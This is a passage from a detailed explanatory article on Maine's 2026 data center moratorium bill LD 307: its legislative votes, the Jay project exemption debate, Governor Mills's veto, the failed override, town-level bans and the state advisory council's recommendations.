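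The committee then shortened the ban. The version it voted on in March would have ended 90 days after the next legislature's first session, which Sachs expected to be around October 2027. The final text set the end date as November 1, 2027, eight months earlier than in the February draft.

On March 5 the committee backed the bill 8-5 along party lines, the Sun Journal reported. FastDemocracy's *HP 207, An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities And Technology* (2026) lists 11 votes in favor and two against. Both counts can be right, because the committee sent the full legislature three recommendations: pass the bill with Amendment A, pass it with Amendment B, or reject it. All eight Democrats and three Republicans are listed as voting yes, including Republican Senator Matt Harrington, who fiercely opposed the moratorium. Most likely, the eight Democrats supported Amendment A, the three Republicans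 supported Amendment B, which included exemptions, and the other two Republicans supported rejecting the bill.

### Why the bill moved so quickly

Sachs already had a bill in the right committee, so the committee could replace its text and nobody had to file a new one. This saved time, but the ban never had a public hearing of its own. FastDemocracy lists 31 pieces of written testimony, all from February 5, when the bill proposed only a council. None came from a data center developer or from officials in Jay, Sanford or Limestone. Opponents had a fair complaint, especially since supporters were criticizing developers for giving residents too little notice.

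The fights in Wiscasset and Lewiston were also recent; Lewiston's council had voted seven weeks before the hearing. In a statement from the Maine House Democrats, Sachs said people and communities across the state had been asking for a temporary pause since she brought the bill forward.

A ban also seemed unlikely to do much harm in early February, because there were few projects for it to stop. That changed within weeks, when Harrington revealed the Sanford project and the plan for Jay became public. Supporters treated the new projects as proof that the state needed to act quickly. Their argument had some merit, but the pause would now hurt Sanford and Jay, and Shapiro's original reason for it no longer applied.

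Democrats controlled both chambers, so they didn't need Republican votes to pass an ordinary bill. They did need some to override a veto.

### When did the legislature pass LD 307?

The legislature passed LD 307 on April 14, although some news reports gave an earlier date. On April 9, Budion reported that lawmakers had given the bill "final approval" but that it was still waiting for funding. The House had voted to enact it the day before, but the Senate had only approved its text.

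| Date | Chamber | What members voted on | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Choosing the version with Amendment A | 80 | 62 |
| April 6 | House | Adding an exemption process | 29 | 115 |
| April 6 | House | Approving the bill's text | 82 | 62 |
| April 8 | Senate | Choosing the version with Amendment A | 21 | 14 |
| April 8 | House | Enactment, before funding | 83 | 66 |
| April 14 | House | Final enactment | 79 | 62 |
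| April 14 | Senate | Final enactment | 21 | 13 |
| April 29 | House | Overriding the veto | 72 | 65 |

LD 307 was delayed because the council needed $95,000. In Maine, bills that need money outside the budget wait on a list called the special appropriations table until the budget committee decides which ones to fund. LD 307 went onto the list on April 9. That weekend, the committee chose about 60 of the 253 bills on the list for funding, including LD 307 (Davis, 2026, *Budget committee funds data center ban, dozens of other measures*).

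The committee moved the council's cost from the state's general fund to an account at the Public Utilities Commission (PUC). According to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* on the change, the energy department could ask the PUC to reimburse it for supporting the council. Charges on regulated utilities fund the PUC, so ratepayers could have paid for a study meant to protect them. If Maine's residential electricity customers had paid the full amount, it would have cost them only about 13 cents each.

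The new funding source changed the bill, so both chambers had to approve the text again before voting on enactment. The House therefore enacted LD 307 twice, with 83 yes votes the first time and 79 the second. Eight more members were absent for the second vote, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed sides.

The Senate backed the bill 21-14 in an earlier vote and 21-13 in the final one. The Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026) shows that Senator Jeff Timberlake, an Androscoggin Republican, was excused from the final vote. He had spoken against the bill on April 8, so his absence probably accounts for the missing no vote.

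Mills dated her veto letter April 24. LegiScan's summary gives the date of the veto as April 29, which is when the House voted on it.

### Could Jay have met Amendment B's tests?

Amendment B would have paused the same projects for the same period, but a developer could have asked the PUC for an exemption. The PUC would have heard evidence from the parties in a formal proceeding and could have attached conditions to protect ratepayers or water. It could also have refused a project that met every test. The Maine Legislature estimated that the PUC would need $201,608 for consultants to do this work.

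An exempt data center couldn't have increased its demand before November 2027 without returning to the PUC, and no such increase could have brought its draw through a utility's equipment above 100 MW. If the data center lowered delivery rates, the PUC would have had to pass the savings on to ratepayers. Amendment B also barred new state financial incentives for any data center of 20 MW or more during the pause, which made it stricter than Amendment A on incentives.

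The table compares the tests with what was publicly known about Jay in April 2026.

| Amendment B's test | Could Jay have met it? |
|---|---|
| Control of the site before the law took effect | Yes, JGT2 had owned it since 2023 |
| A connection agreement, or written confirmation from the utility that it had capacity without upgrades paid for through rates | Probably, if CMP put its assurance to McDonald in writing |
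| Ability to sign a construction or redevelopment contract in good time | Probably, while Sentinel was involved |
| Ability to commit substantial money in good time | Uncertain, since Sentinel was still looking for customers |
| An arrangement to pay the full cost of any upgrades | Probably, if the site needed none |
| No material increase in delivery costs for ratepayers | Probably |
| Demand no higher than the utility had documented | Yes at 82 MW, but not for later growth to 200 MW |
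| No material harm to local water supplies | Probably, at less than 1 percent of the mill's former use |
| No material increase in costs for other natural gas customers | Unclear, because the plans for gas turbines kept changing |

Jay therefore had a reasonable case in April, with money as its weakest point. But LD 307 had no emergency clause, so it would have taken effect 90 days after lawmakers adjourned, in the summer of 2026, and the PUC couldn't have heard the case before then. After Sentinel pulled out in June, JGT2 would have had to show that it could finance a $550 million project with no operator, and the PUC would probably have rejected the application.

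Under Amendment B, JGT2 could have tried again with a new operator. Only the tests for the site and the electrical connection had to be met before the law took effect, and those were Jay's strongest points. The amendment might have left Jay much as it was by December, with a promising building but no one to run it.

### Why did the House reject an exemption?

The House voted on a separate exemption on April 6, which Sachs had offered as an amendment to Amendment A. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* shows that it too would have relied on the PUC to review projects. Mills had spoken in favor of an exemption for Jay, and the amendment may have been an attempt to let members vote on one. Sachs voted against her own amendment, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 735* (2026).

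Twenty-nine members voted for the exemption and 115 voted against it. Later that day, 82 members voted for the bill and six didn't vote, so at least 27 of the 115 must also have voted against the bill.

Opponents of exempting Jay included Representatives Billy Bob Faulkingham and Jack Ducharme, two Republicans who also spoke against the moratorium. Some opponents may have disliked favoring one town, and others may have seen that Mills was more likely to veto a bill without the exemption. Mills did veto the bill, which didn't exempt Jay.

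During the override debate, Representative Ambureen Rana, a Bangor Democrat who supported the bill, argued that exceptions for particular places wouldn't work because a data center's effects could cross town lines. Representative Tracy Quint, a Hodgdon Republican, thought both parties had failed the state by refusing to exempt Jay, according to Kail in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*, but still voted to override.

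Rana was right about electricity prices, which a town's select board has no reason to consider on behalf of the whole state. But Amendment B would have addressed that by having the PUC judge the effect on all ratepayers. The legislature could have exempted projects that met statewide tests without exempting any town by name.

### Would the data centers have gone to coal states?

Harrington argued on April 8 that developers would build the same data centers elsewhere, in "states that use 70% coal power", and that Maine would be "the tailpipe for that". Harrington was largely right that developers would build elsewhere, because they often consider several states at once and a pause in Maine wouldn't have reduced demand for computing.

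The coal figure is much too high for a typical alternative site. Coal generates roughly a sixth of US electricity, and only a few states, such as West Virginia, get around 70 percent or more of their power from it. Virginia, the center of the industry, relies mainly on natural gas and nuclear, though it shares a regional grid with coal plants in other states.

A rough calculation shows how much the destination matters. A gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, and a coal plant about 1 ton. Suppose the Jay data center ran at 80 percent of its 82 MW maximum and used about 575,000 MWh a year:

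- If New England's gas plants supplied it, it would cause about 230,000 tons of emissions a year.
- On a grid with 70 percent coal and 30 percent gas, it would cause about 470,000 tons.
- On another grid where gas plants met the extra demand, it would again cause about 230,000 tons.

Moving a data center to a coal state would therefore double its emissions, but moving it to most other places would change them much less. Carbon dioxide warms Maine the same amount wherever it is emitted. Other pollutants from coal plants to the west and south can blow into the state, so Harrington's "tailpipe" remark had some basis.

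Harrington also said in March that data centers in Maine could use clean energy. That would reduce emissions only if a project added new clean power. If a data center in Jay used hydropower that would otherwise serve the grid, a gas plant elsewhere in New England would probably have to run more.

### Jobs, local control and the cost of waiting

Republicans mostly argued about jobs. Timberlake didn't want to hold back a community that was "dying for commerce", and Ducharme said the bill would put "a closed sign on the big green bridge in Kittery", where the main highway enters the state. The pause was probably too short and narrow to damage Maine's reputation with businesses. It would have affected Jay more seriously, though the town stood to gain more from property taxes than from the 100 or so permanent jobs.

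McDonald told the select board that the moratorium "would kill" the Jay project, The Maine Monitor reported. Representative Daniel Ankeles, a Brunswick Democrat, thought the project might have survived an 18-month pause in some form.

McDonald told the Sun Journal in April that the developers had every permit they needed to start construction but lacked some they would need afterward. Sentinel planned to open early in 2028, a few months after the ban was due to expire, so the delay could have been short. But lawmakers could have extended the ban, and few investors would put hundreds of millions of dollars into a building before knowing whether the state would let it operate. McDonald was probably closer to the truth, even if he overstated how ready the project was.

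Foster made the best case for local control. He said people in Jay knew what was best for their town and remembered the pollution well enough to be glad it was gone. LD 307 would have overruled a select board that wanted the project, while state officials were praising the idea of listening to residents. His earlier claim that existing environmental and local rules made a moratorium unnecessary was weaker, because those rules did little to stop a data center from shifting electricity costs to other customers.

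Harrington called the bill "a solution in search of a problem" at the committee vote, though he had just revealed a large data center project in his own district. He also suggested that Sachs was pursuing a "personal vendetta" over a comment he had made. Representative Valli Geiger, a Rockland Democrat, said the accusation disappointed her and argued that most people didn't want data centers in their communities.

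Faulkingham cited national security, saying the country's enemies would keep building data centers. Maine could have had little effect on that competition in 18 months. The Jay data center would have used 575,000 MWh a year, about 0.3 percent of the electricity all US data centers used in 2024.

Supporters exaggerated too. Ankeles warned that if the override failed, "our electric bills will take further damage" (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Maine still had no large data centers, so a failed override removed one protection against higher bills but would not itself raise them.

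Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Hancock County Democrat, argued more carefully that data centers might be welcome at some point, but Maine didn't yet have the rules to make sure they would at least do no harm. Without such rules, she expected residents to keep stopping projects locally. Lewiston's experience supports her view, since councilors there liked parts of the proposal but didn't trust the process. Better rules might have helped developers as well as ratepayers, although they wouldn't have satisfied people who simply didn't want a data center nearby.

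### Why did Mills veto the bill?

Mills explained the veto in a letter printed in *The Advance Journal and Calendar of the House of Representatives* (Maine House of Representatives, 2026). She supported the bill's goals, called a moratorium appropriate and promised to create a study group by executive order. But she objected that the bill would stop the Jay project, which the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had asked her to exempt.

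The letter also argues that federal and state rules would protect the public from harm by the Jay project "as well as any other proposed data center in Maine". If that were true, the state would have little need for a moratorium. Mills could have answered that permits deal with local harm, while the moratorium was mainly about electricity costs. Her case for exempting Jay would then depend on the claim that reusing the mill would spare ratepayers higher costs. That claim was stronger for the cost of wires than for the cost of power supply.

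Sachs disputed the facts during the override debate. She said that some of Jay's permits were for an earlier project, that the state hadn't issued others, and that town officials learned about the data center only after she introduced her bill. She also said that the energy committee had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy but never received it, and that Mills had turned down or ignored several requests to meet or provide details.

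The new permit applications JGT2 filed in November partly support her, since they suggest the spring permits didn't cover everything it wanted to build. Mills had accurately written that the project had "several permits", but the phrase made the project sound further along than it was.

Mills was running for the US Senate at the time, and Kail noted that she trailed Graham Platner, an oyster farmer and veteran, in polls of the Democratic primary. The veto would have been a strange campaign decision, because she needed Democratic votes and most Democratic lawmakers and the state's environmental groups wanted the bill. It might have helped her more with mill workers and construction unions, or in a general election. She had left the race by May 1.

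Mills's ties to the area are a simpler explanation. She described herself in the letter as a longtime resident of Franklin County, where Jay is, and she had announced the site's previous redevelopment plan in person. No public evidence shows that the Senate race changed her decision.

### The override vote

An override needed two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. On April 29, after more than an hour of debate, the House voted 72-65 to override, 20 short of the 92 votes needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026).

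The bill would have failed even with full attendance. Thirteen members missed the vote, including Kessler, who had supported the moratorium in committee. If all 13 had voted yes, the total would have been 85 out of 150, still 15 short of the two-thirds needed. The bill had never reached that threshold in the House, where its highest total was 83, on April 8.

Kail reported that the Senate had also upheld the veto, by 20-11, but the legislative record shows no Senate vote on the veto. A vetoed bill returns first to the chamber where it began, so LD 307 died when the House failed to override the veto. The 20-11 vote may have been on another bill. An override vote would have been closer in the Senate than in the House, because the 21 senators who supported LD 307 on April 14 were only two short of two-thirds of those voting.

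Sachs told the House that Mills had given up protection for 1.4 million residents in exchange for one project that promised 100 jobs without proof. That describes the veto's effect fairly, but lawmakers had voted down an exemption they knew Mills wanted. An exemption with strict tests would have allowed at most the Jay project, and perhaps not even that, while still pausing projects like the one in Sanford. The supporters who rejected it took a large risk of a veto to stop one 82 MW data center.

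### Similar bills in other states

New York's moratorium came from its governor, so it avoided the kind of conflict that ended Maine's bill.

Vermont's governor vetoed a data center bill a month after Mills did. The bill, H.727, was about "sustainable data center deployment", which suggests that lawmakers wanted to regulate data centers without banning them. The Vermont Legislature's *Roll Call Vote Record* (2026) shows that the House voted 83-52 to override the veto on May 29, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed.

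## What have Maine's towns and state agencies done about these concerns since the veto?

At least eight Maine towns voted on November 3, 2026, to ban new data centers, seven of them for 180 days and North Berwick permanently. Governor Mills had already signed a law that took some tax breaks away from data centers. The PUC then began gathering information on large data centers, and the Advisory Council published draft recommendations in early December. A state senator has resubmitted the moratorium bill for 2027, and the incoming governor has said she would sign a moratorium.

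### How a town can pause data centers

Maine is a home rule state, so towns can write their own land-use rules as long as state law doesn't forbid them. Sachs told Bloomberg Government that few zoning rules apply across the whole state, but communities can set stricter ones. The veto of LD 307, which would have made one decision for all of Maine, left the decision to each town.

Section 4356 of Title 30-A, the state's municipal law, governs local moratoriums. A town can stop processing or issuing permits for up to 180 days if development would overburden public facilities such as roads and sewers, or if the town's existing rules can't prevent serious public harm. It can renew the moratorium for 180 days at a time, but each time it has to find that the problem remains and that it is making reasonable progress on it. For data centers, progress mostly means writing an ordinance that covers where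 they can go, how much noise they can make and what developers have to disclose.

It helps towns to adopt rules early, because in Maine a new ordinance usually doesn't apply to an application that officials have already started to review in substance, unless the town explicitly makes the ordinance retroactive. A town that waits for a developer to arrive may end up writing its rules in a hurry or arguing in court about which rules apply.

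Some Maine towns and cities have adopted their own moratoriums. Bangor's council passed a six-month moratorium on April 13, the day before the legislature's final vote on LD 307. One member cited the lack of a state "policy framework". Sanford adopted a 91-day pause. Westbrook and Brunswick were considering moratoriums around the time the Advisory Council first met in June, according to Mainebiz's *Maine data center council powers up for first meeting*. Scarborough, a suburb of Portland, adopted a 180-day ban in June, which halted a plan for a data center there. The ban will expire in December unless the town renews it.

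### Eight towns vote in November

The November results were lopsided, according to The Maine Monitor. In North Berwick, 78 percent of voters approved the permanent ban. *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026), a statement from the Maine Senate Democrats, lists the other towns as Wells, Eliot, Brownfield, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus and Wiscasset.

Together these towns have roughly 35,000 residents, less than 3 percent of the state's population, so the votes closed off only a little of Maine to developers. Some of the towns could learn from a data center dispute nearby, since Sabattus borders Lewiston and Peru is a short drive from Jay.

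In November 2025, Wiscasset's selectboard paused data center proposals only for land the town had acquired because of unpaid taxes. A moratorium on permits also covers private land, so it would stop a developer who bought a site from someone other than the town.

If the temporary bans took effect on the day of the vote, they will expire around May 2, 2027. If the towns can show some progress by then, one renewal would extend the bans to October 29, three days before LD 307's statewide pause would have ended.

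North Berwick's ban, by contrast, is a lasting land-use rule, so the 180-day limit doesn't apply and the town doesn't have to keep justifying it. Voters can still repeal it. The town's large Pratt & Whitney factory, which makes jet engine parts, probably makes it easier to turn away a big new taxpayer than it would be in Jay.

### Why ban something nobody has proposed?

In September, Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in central Maine, was considering a six-month ban on data centers even though one was unlikely to be built there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). The town isn't among the eight that voted in November.

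There is a reasonable case for a ban like this, even when nobody is trying to build a data center. The town gives up very little, and a data center that already has its permits is very hard to stop. Residents also might not hear about a project until officials have been discussing it for months, as happened in Wiscasset and Lewiston. And a town with an empty mill and no rules on data centers might find, as Jay did, that it has no permit vote to hold.

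The legal test is the weak point, because a town with no prospective developer can't easily argue that its roads and sewers are about to be overwhelmed. It would have to rely on the other legal ground, that its existing rules are inadequate. That is probably true of most small towns in Maine, since hardly any wrote their ordinances with data centers in mind. A court might still want to see what serious harm the town expected, but it would consider the question only if someone sued, and a developer with no plans in Dover-Foxcroft has no reason to do so.

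Dover-Foxcroft's interest also suggests that opposition to data centers follows party lines less closely in towns than it did in the legislature, where most Republicans voted against LD 307.

### What a local ban can't do

A town can keep a data center away from its own neighborhoods but can't stop one elsewhere from connecting to the grid, so people in North Berwick would still share the regional costs of a large data center in Jay.

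| Concern | What a town can do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of local wires | Refuse projects within its borders | Set terms for large customers through the PUC |
| Wholesale electricity prices | Very little | Encourage new supply and flexible use, within regional and federal rules |
| Water | Limit use through local ordinances | Change the permits for withdrawals and discharges |
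| Noise and location | Use zoning | Apply site permits to more projects |
| Secrecy | Decline to sign NDAs, or publish more of each deal | Restrict NDAs by law |
| Tax breaks | Decline to offer rebates | Close state programs to data centers |

Local bans are therefore well suited to the objections that mattered most in Wiscasset and Lewiston, which were about secrecy, money and place, but not to the argument about electricity bills that lawmakers used to pass LD 307. Bans in only some towns could even steer developers toward towns less able to negotiate, without reducing data centers' effect on anyone's bill.

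### LD 713 and the tax breaks

Mills signed LD 713 on April 23, the day before she vetoed the moratorium. The law bars data centers from Maine's business tax incentive programs, including the property tax exemption for business equipment.

If Lewiston's rejected project had gone ahead under the exemption, the state would have reimbursed the city $465,000 a year, half of the tax the city was giving up on the equipment. Under LD 713, the developer of a similar project would owe the city the full tax, about $930,000 a year, and the state would reimburse nothing.

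The city might not have kept all of the money, though. A town that wants a data center could still offer a rebate like Lewiston's to offset some of what LD 713 took away.

LD 713 addresses the complaint about public money but not electricity rates. Mills could sign it without stopping the Jay project.

### The executive order of April 29

Mills issued the order creating the Advisory Council hours after the House failed to override her veto (The Maine Wire, 2026). The order does not include a moratorium. A governor can use an executive order to direct what state agencies study and prioritize, but not to suspend the laws under which towns and agencies issue permits.

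The State of Maine's *Executive Order 5* (2026) opens with a fairly relaxed view of the problem. It cites forecasts of limited large-scale development in Maine and New England compared with other regions, though it notes growing interest in building there. It also says Mainers support redeveloping former industrial sites, which brings Jay to mind.

The more urgent part went to the Department of Energy Resources, which had to start work with the PUC right away instead of waiting for the council. The Maine Data Center Advisory Council lists three aims:

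- protect customers from higher supply costs, including the cost of building too many power plants;
- protect them from higher transmission and distribution costs, including the cost of stranded equipment;
- develop market and regulatory mechanisms so that whoever causes a data center's costs pays all of them.

The aim of not building too many power plants matters even though the state's big utilities don't own any, because Maine directs those utilities to sign long-term contracts with generators. Customers pay for the contracts whether or not the power turns out to be worth the price. If the state arranged new supply for a data center that never opened, households could end up paying for it, as they now do for community solar.

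All three aims apply only as far as the law permits, a large qualification because federal regulators oversee transmission rates and the wholesale markets.

The council closely resembles the one LD 307 would have created. Energy agencies and utilities hold six of its 17 seats, compared with six of 14 in the bill. The State of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council* had described a 15-person body, so the council grew by two before it met. Jack Shapiro, who suggested a moratorium at the February hearing, has a seat. So do an electricians' union and a construction company, whose members and employees could get work building data centers.

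No data center developer is on the council. The member who comes closest to representing data center operators is probably the chief information officer of the Jackson Laboratory, a genetics research institute in Bar Harbor. Without a developer, the council is less likely to write rules that suit the industry, but also more likely to miss practical problems with its rules.

### The PUC opens a docket

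In a May 20 letter, the Department of Energy Resources encouraged the PUC to gather information on the existing processes for large data centers. The department said it wanted short- and mid-term strategies to "protect and benefit Maine ratepayers" (State of Maine, 2026). The PUC responded by opening docket 2026-00142.

*Acadia Center Submits Comments Regarding Data Centers in Maine* (Berman and Poplavska, 2026) describes the docket as an informal investigation. The PUC can use this kind of investigation to collect facts and opinions before deciding whether to do more. To impose something like a large-load tariff, it would normally need a formal case in which utilities and other parties could present evidence and challenge each other's.

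The Acadia Center, a clean energy group, and the Natural Resources Council of Maine filed joint comments in June. The comments focused on clean energy, new approaches by utilities, Maine's particular needs, and community engagement.

Starting with an informal investigation was sensible while Maine had no large data centers to regulate. But if a developer reached an agreement with a utility in the meantime, the old rules would apply. An investigation doesn't protect ratepayers until the PUC acts on what it learns, and the moratorium's supporters had wanted to protect them during that period.

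### Who took part in the surveys and listening sessions?

By its July 9 meeting, the Maine Data Center Advisory Council was on its third survey of the public, in which it asked people about regulating data centers' energy use and had them rank priority topics (*July 9 DCAC Meeting Summary*, 2026).

These surveys can't show what Mainers in general think. One drew only 37 responses, and the slides from the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) labeled it "not a scientific survey". The sample wasn't random because people chose to respond, and those who did were probably more worried than average, or more interested in seeing a data center built. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

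The advisory council held two listening sessions on Zoom, one on a Thursday afternoon in August, when many people are at work, and the other on a Tuesday evening in September. Most speakers were worried about data centers, but some feared that Maine would lose out by refusing them, according to *Mainers tell advisory council they’re concerned about data centers* (Budion, 2026). The council also took written comments for nine days, asking which recommendations it should consider and what else it needed to know.

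Comments like these are more useful for finding problems than for measuring public opinion. Someone who lives near an old mill may know about a well or a noise problem that a state agency has missed.

The November votes are better evidence of public opinion because they took place at a general election, where anyone registered in town could vote. But they have a similar weakness, since the towns that put a ban on the ballot were probably the ones where people already wanted it. North Berwick's 78 percent is weak evidence of how Jay or Limestone would have voted.

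### What the council recommended in December

Over the summer, the council considered the environment, energy and economic development, in that order, and in the autumn it used what it had heard to develop policy. Its draft came out in the first week of December. The council concluded that Maine needs thorough protections against data centers, Budion reported, and made recommendations on all three subjects.

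The economic recommendations seem to go further than LD 713. They would remove several incentives that developers often seek, according to *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026). In other states, developers commonly ask for sales tax exemptions on servers, property tax rebates and discounted electricity.

Losing incentives would hurt some projects much more than others. Rules like these might not have changed the plans in Jay much beyond what LD 713 had already done, but Lewiston's project might not have worked without its rebate. The rules could discourage a 24 MW data center in a downtown mill while doing little to stop a much bigger one with richer backers. Still, a town takes a risk if it depends on a project that needs such a large rebate to survive.

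The council could recommend what the PUC should require of large customers to address concerns about rates and the grid. The main gap it had heard about in water oversight involved public supplies. Host communities had a different problem, since better state permits wouldn't have helped people in Wiscasset find out who wanted to build there.

Radio host Matt Gagnon discussed the draft on December 4 and questioned whether the state should treat data centers differently from other industries, according to WGAN's *Maine's Data Center Debate* (2026). He has a point about electricity and water. A factory that drew 82 MW would need the same wires as a data center of that size and could leave the same costs behind if it closed. Rules based on how much power or water a customer uses would be fairer than rules based on what is inside the building, and harder to dodge by relabeling the building.

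The argument is weaker for tax breaks. States usually give them in exchange for jobs, and data centers create few jobs for the money invested in them. A state can reasonably decide that it gets less in return from a data center than from a sawmill.

The public has until 5 p.m. on December 11 to comment on the draft. The council had scheduled a one-hour meeting for the morning before that deadline, so members may have to discuss the draft before seeing all the comments. They would then have seven weeks to revise it before the final report is due on January 29, 2027.

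### The moratorium comes back

On November 12, Senator Nicole Grohoski and Representative Sophie Warren, a Scarborough Democrat who had just won a Senate seat, announced their plan for the new legislature. Grohoski has resubmitted LD 307's moratorium without the study council, because Mills's council is already doing that work. The pause would still end on November 1, 2027.

This time the bill has an emergency preamble, which would let it take effect as soon as the governor signs it. Without the preamble, if lawmakers finish in mid-June, as they normally must in the first year of a legislature, the law would start in mid-September and the moratorium would last about seven weeks.

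The emergency preamble makes the bill harder to pass because it requires the votes of two-thirds of all elected members, or 101 in the House and 24 in the Senate. LD 307 never got more than 83 votes in the House or 21 in the Senate. Democrats have larger majorities in the new legislature, but Grohoski may still need Republican votes. She said she was confident of "united, bipartisan support". If she falls short, lawmakers could drop the preamble and pass the bill by a simple majority, but the pause would then have little effect unless they also moved its end date.

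The bill matters most for Jay, where JGT2 applied for new state permits three days before the announcement. If the new bill keeps LD 307's wording and takes effect before JGT2 has those permits, the project would have to wait until November. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree's remark that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers suggests she wouldn't insist on the exemption Mills wanted.

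Warren's bill would turn the council's main recommendations into law. She submitted it before the council had published a draft, so the details will presumably come later. Warren wants the bill to protect ratepayers, water and land, and to make sure data centers bring good jobs and other benefits to nearby communities. Butts also quotes Sarah Woodbury of Maine Conservation Voters, an environmental group, who supported a pause so the state could have rules in place "instead of scrambling after the fact".

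Lawmakers will get the council's final report on January 29 and would have until about mid-June to agree on new rules. If those rules passed as ordinary laws, they would take effect in September, leaving the PUC and other agencies only a few weeks to work out the details before the moratorium ended. Grohoski and Warren could give the agencies more time by making the second bill an emergency measure too, or by choosing a later end date for the moratorium.
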